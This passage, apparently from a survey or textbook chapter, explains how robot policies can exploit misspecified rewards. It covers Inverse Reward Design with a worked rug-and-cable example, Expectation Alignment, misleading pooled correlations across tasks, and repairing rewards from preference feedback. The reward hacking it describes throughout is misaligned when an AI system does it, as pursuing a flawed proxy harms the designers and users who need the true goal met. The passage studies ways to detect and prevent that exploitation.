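Distance alone doesn't identify a bad policy, however. Luo and colleagues found that their Robometer policies ended about as far from the initial policy, in KL divergence, as policies trained on rewards that didn't increase wrong-object failures. Both bounds also require the new policy to avoid anything the base policy never does. If the base policy never opens the middle drawer, neither bound covers a policy that opens it.

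### Treating the written reward as evidence

The methods above still maximise the proxy, but within a limit. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot instead treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. A designer writes a reward with certain training scenes in mind, so it is informative about what they want in those scenes but may be uninformative elsewhere.

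They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour in the training environment $\tilde M$. If $\tilde w$ are the written weights, $w$ the true ones and $\phi(\xi)$ the features of a trajectory $\xi$ (such as its length), then

$$P(\tilde w\mid w,\tilde M)\propto\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^\top\phi(\xi)\mid\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\right]\right)$$

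A larger $\beta$ means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room. The written reward subtracts 1 per step and 3 per square of rug. In the training room, a short route takes 6 steps and crosses two rug squares, while a long route takes 10 steps and avoids the rug. The written reward sends the robot the long way. The designer could also have written a reward with no rug penalty, which would have sent it the short way. With $\beta=1$ and both true penalties equally likely beforehand, the calculation is:

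| True penalty per rug square | Value of long route | Value of short route | Chance of writing the rug penalty | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −10 | −12 | 88% | 98% |
| 0 | −10 | −6 | 2% | 2% |

The robot can be fairly sure that the designer cares about the rug. Suppose the next room has a loose cable on the floor. The written reward gives cables no weight, but the training room had no cables, so a true penalty of 0 or 10 for crossing one would have led to the same behaviour there. If the two penalties were equally likely before, they still are. Crossing the cable takes 6 steps and going round it takes 9, with each step scoring −1. A robot that takes the written reward literally will cross the cable because that route is shorter. A robot that plans for the worst plausible weights assumes the penalty is 10, so it scores crossing at −16 and going round at −9, and goes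 round.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grids where lava appeared only after training, and their robot entered the lava much less often than one that optimised the reward as written. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava, because the classifier could easily misclassify at least one lava square as the target.

The same caution would make the robot avoid a useful unfamiliar object, such as a charging mat. The method also depends on the written reward working well in training, and the experts in Booth and colleagues' study often failed to write one that did.

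One of their approximations treats the behaviour that the written reward produces as if an expert had demonstrated it, and infers the true reward from that behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several rewards usually fit the same behaviour equally well. Such inference also needs a model of how people act on their preferences, and no simple model is accurate.

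### When designer and robot model the world differently

Inverse reward design looks for one true reward that holds in both the training environment and the new one. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) argues that there may be no such reward if the designer misunderstands the robot's world.

In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but the designer is mistaken about which is which. Any reward that looks right to the designer therefore makes the robot press the unsafe switch.

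The example relies on rewarding the button press, since the robot can't act after reaching either end state. If the reward could depend on the state reached, "1 for the safe state" would work in both models. Robot rewards often do depend on the state reached, so this exact case is avoidable. A more likely problem is that designers leave out states they believe are impossible. For example, someone who doesn't know that a robot can climb onto a table won't write a penalty for doing so.

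Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore try to recover the designer's expectations about how often the robot should visit certain states, for example that it should never enter a given square. Their algorithm starts from the designer's model of the world and finds the states that every optimal policy in that model visits, which may be goals, and the states that none visits, which may be forbidden. It then searches for a policy that visits all of the former and avoids all of the latter in the real world. If no such policy exists, it queries the designer about particular states.

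On grids of up to 12 × 12 squares, this took an average of 1 to 14 questions, depending on the task. A version of inverse reward design violated between about one and six expectations on average. That comparison is weak evidence against the original method, because the version tested skipped its probabilistic inference and couldn't ask questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan also made the strong assumptions that their own method had a correct copy of the designer's mistaken model and received truthful answers.

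### Many tasks, cameras and large networks

In a multi-task suite, a correlation pooled over tasks can hide a bad reward. Suppose ten tasks have rewards with the same means and variances. If the proxy matches the true reward perfectly on nine tasks and reverses it on the tenth, the pooled correlation is 0.8, but training on the proxy will still lower the true reward on the tenth. Computing a separate correlation for each task would reveal this, but it requires measuring the true reward on every task.

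Having many tasks could help inverse reward design, since the robot can learn something about cables in every room from a cable in one training room. This works only if the tasks share features and weights. Most embodied suites have separate reward functions for their tasks, and a reward that multiplies several conditions isn't a weighted sum of simple features.

The robot in the rug example recognises the cable as a new kind of object, but a camera-based policy with learned perception may represent it as a stripe on the floor. Asking the designer about states also becomes harder, because they can't usefully answer "do I need to avoid this image?" for millions of images.

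The exact calculations are not possible with large networks. Inverse reward design and Expectation Alignment were both tested on planning problems on small grids. Laidlaw and colleagues' method runs with neural networks, but it uses another trained network to estimate the divergence. If that network underestimates how unusual some behaviour is, the penalty for it will be too small.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, avoid several of these assumptions. They keep the written reward and learn a correction $g$ from people's preferences:

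$$\hat r(s,a,s')=\hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

In one method, a judge compares the new policy's episodes with those of a reference policy, which may perform poorly, after each round of training. The method is designed to leave the written reward unchanged where it ranks episodes as the judge does, and otherwise mainly lowers the reward of the episode the judge rejected. On Pan and colleagues' benchmarks, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

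The preferences in those experiments came from a formula applied to the true reward, not from people. A person comparing two robot videos would have to notice that the wrong drawer was open.
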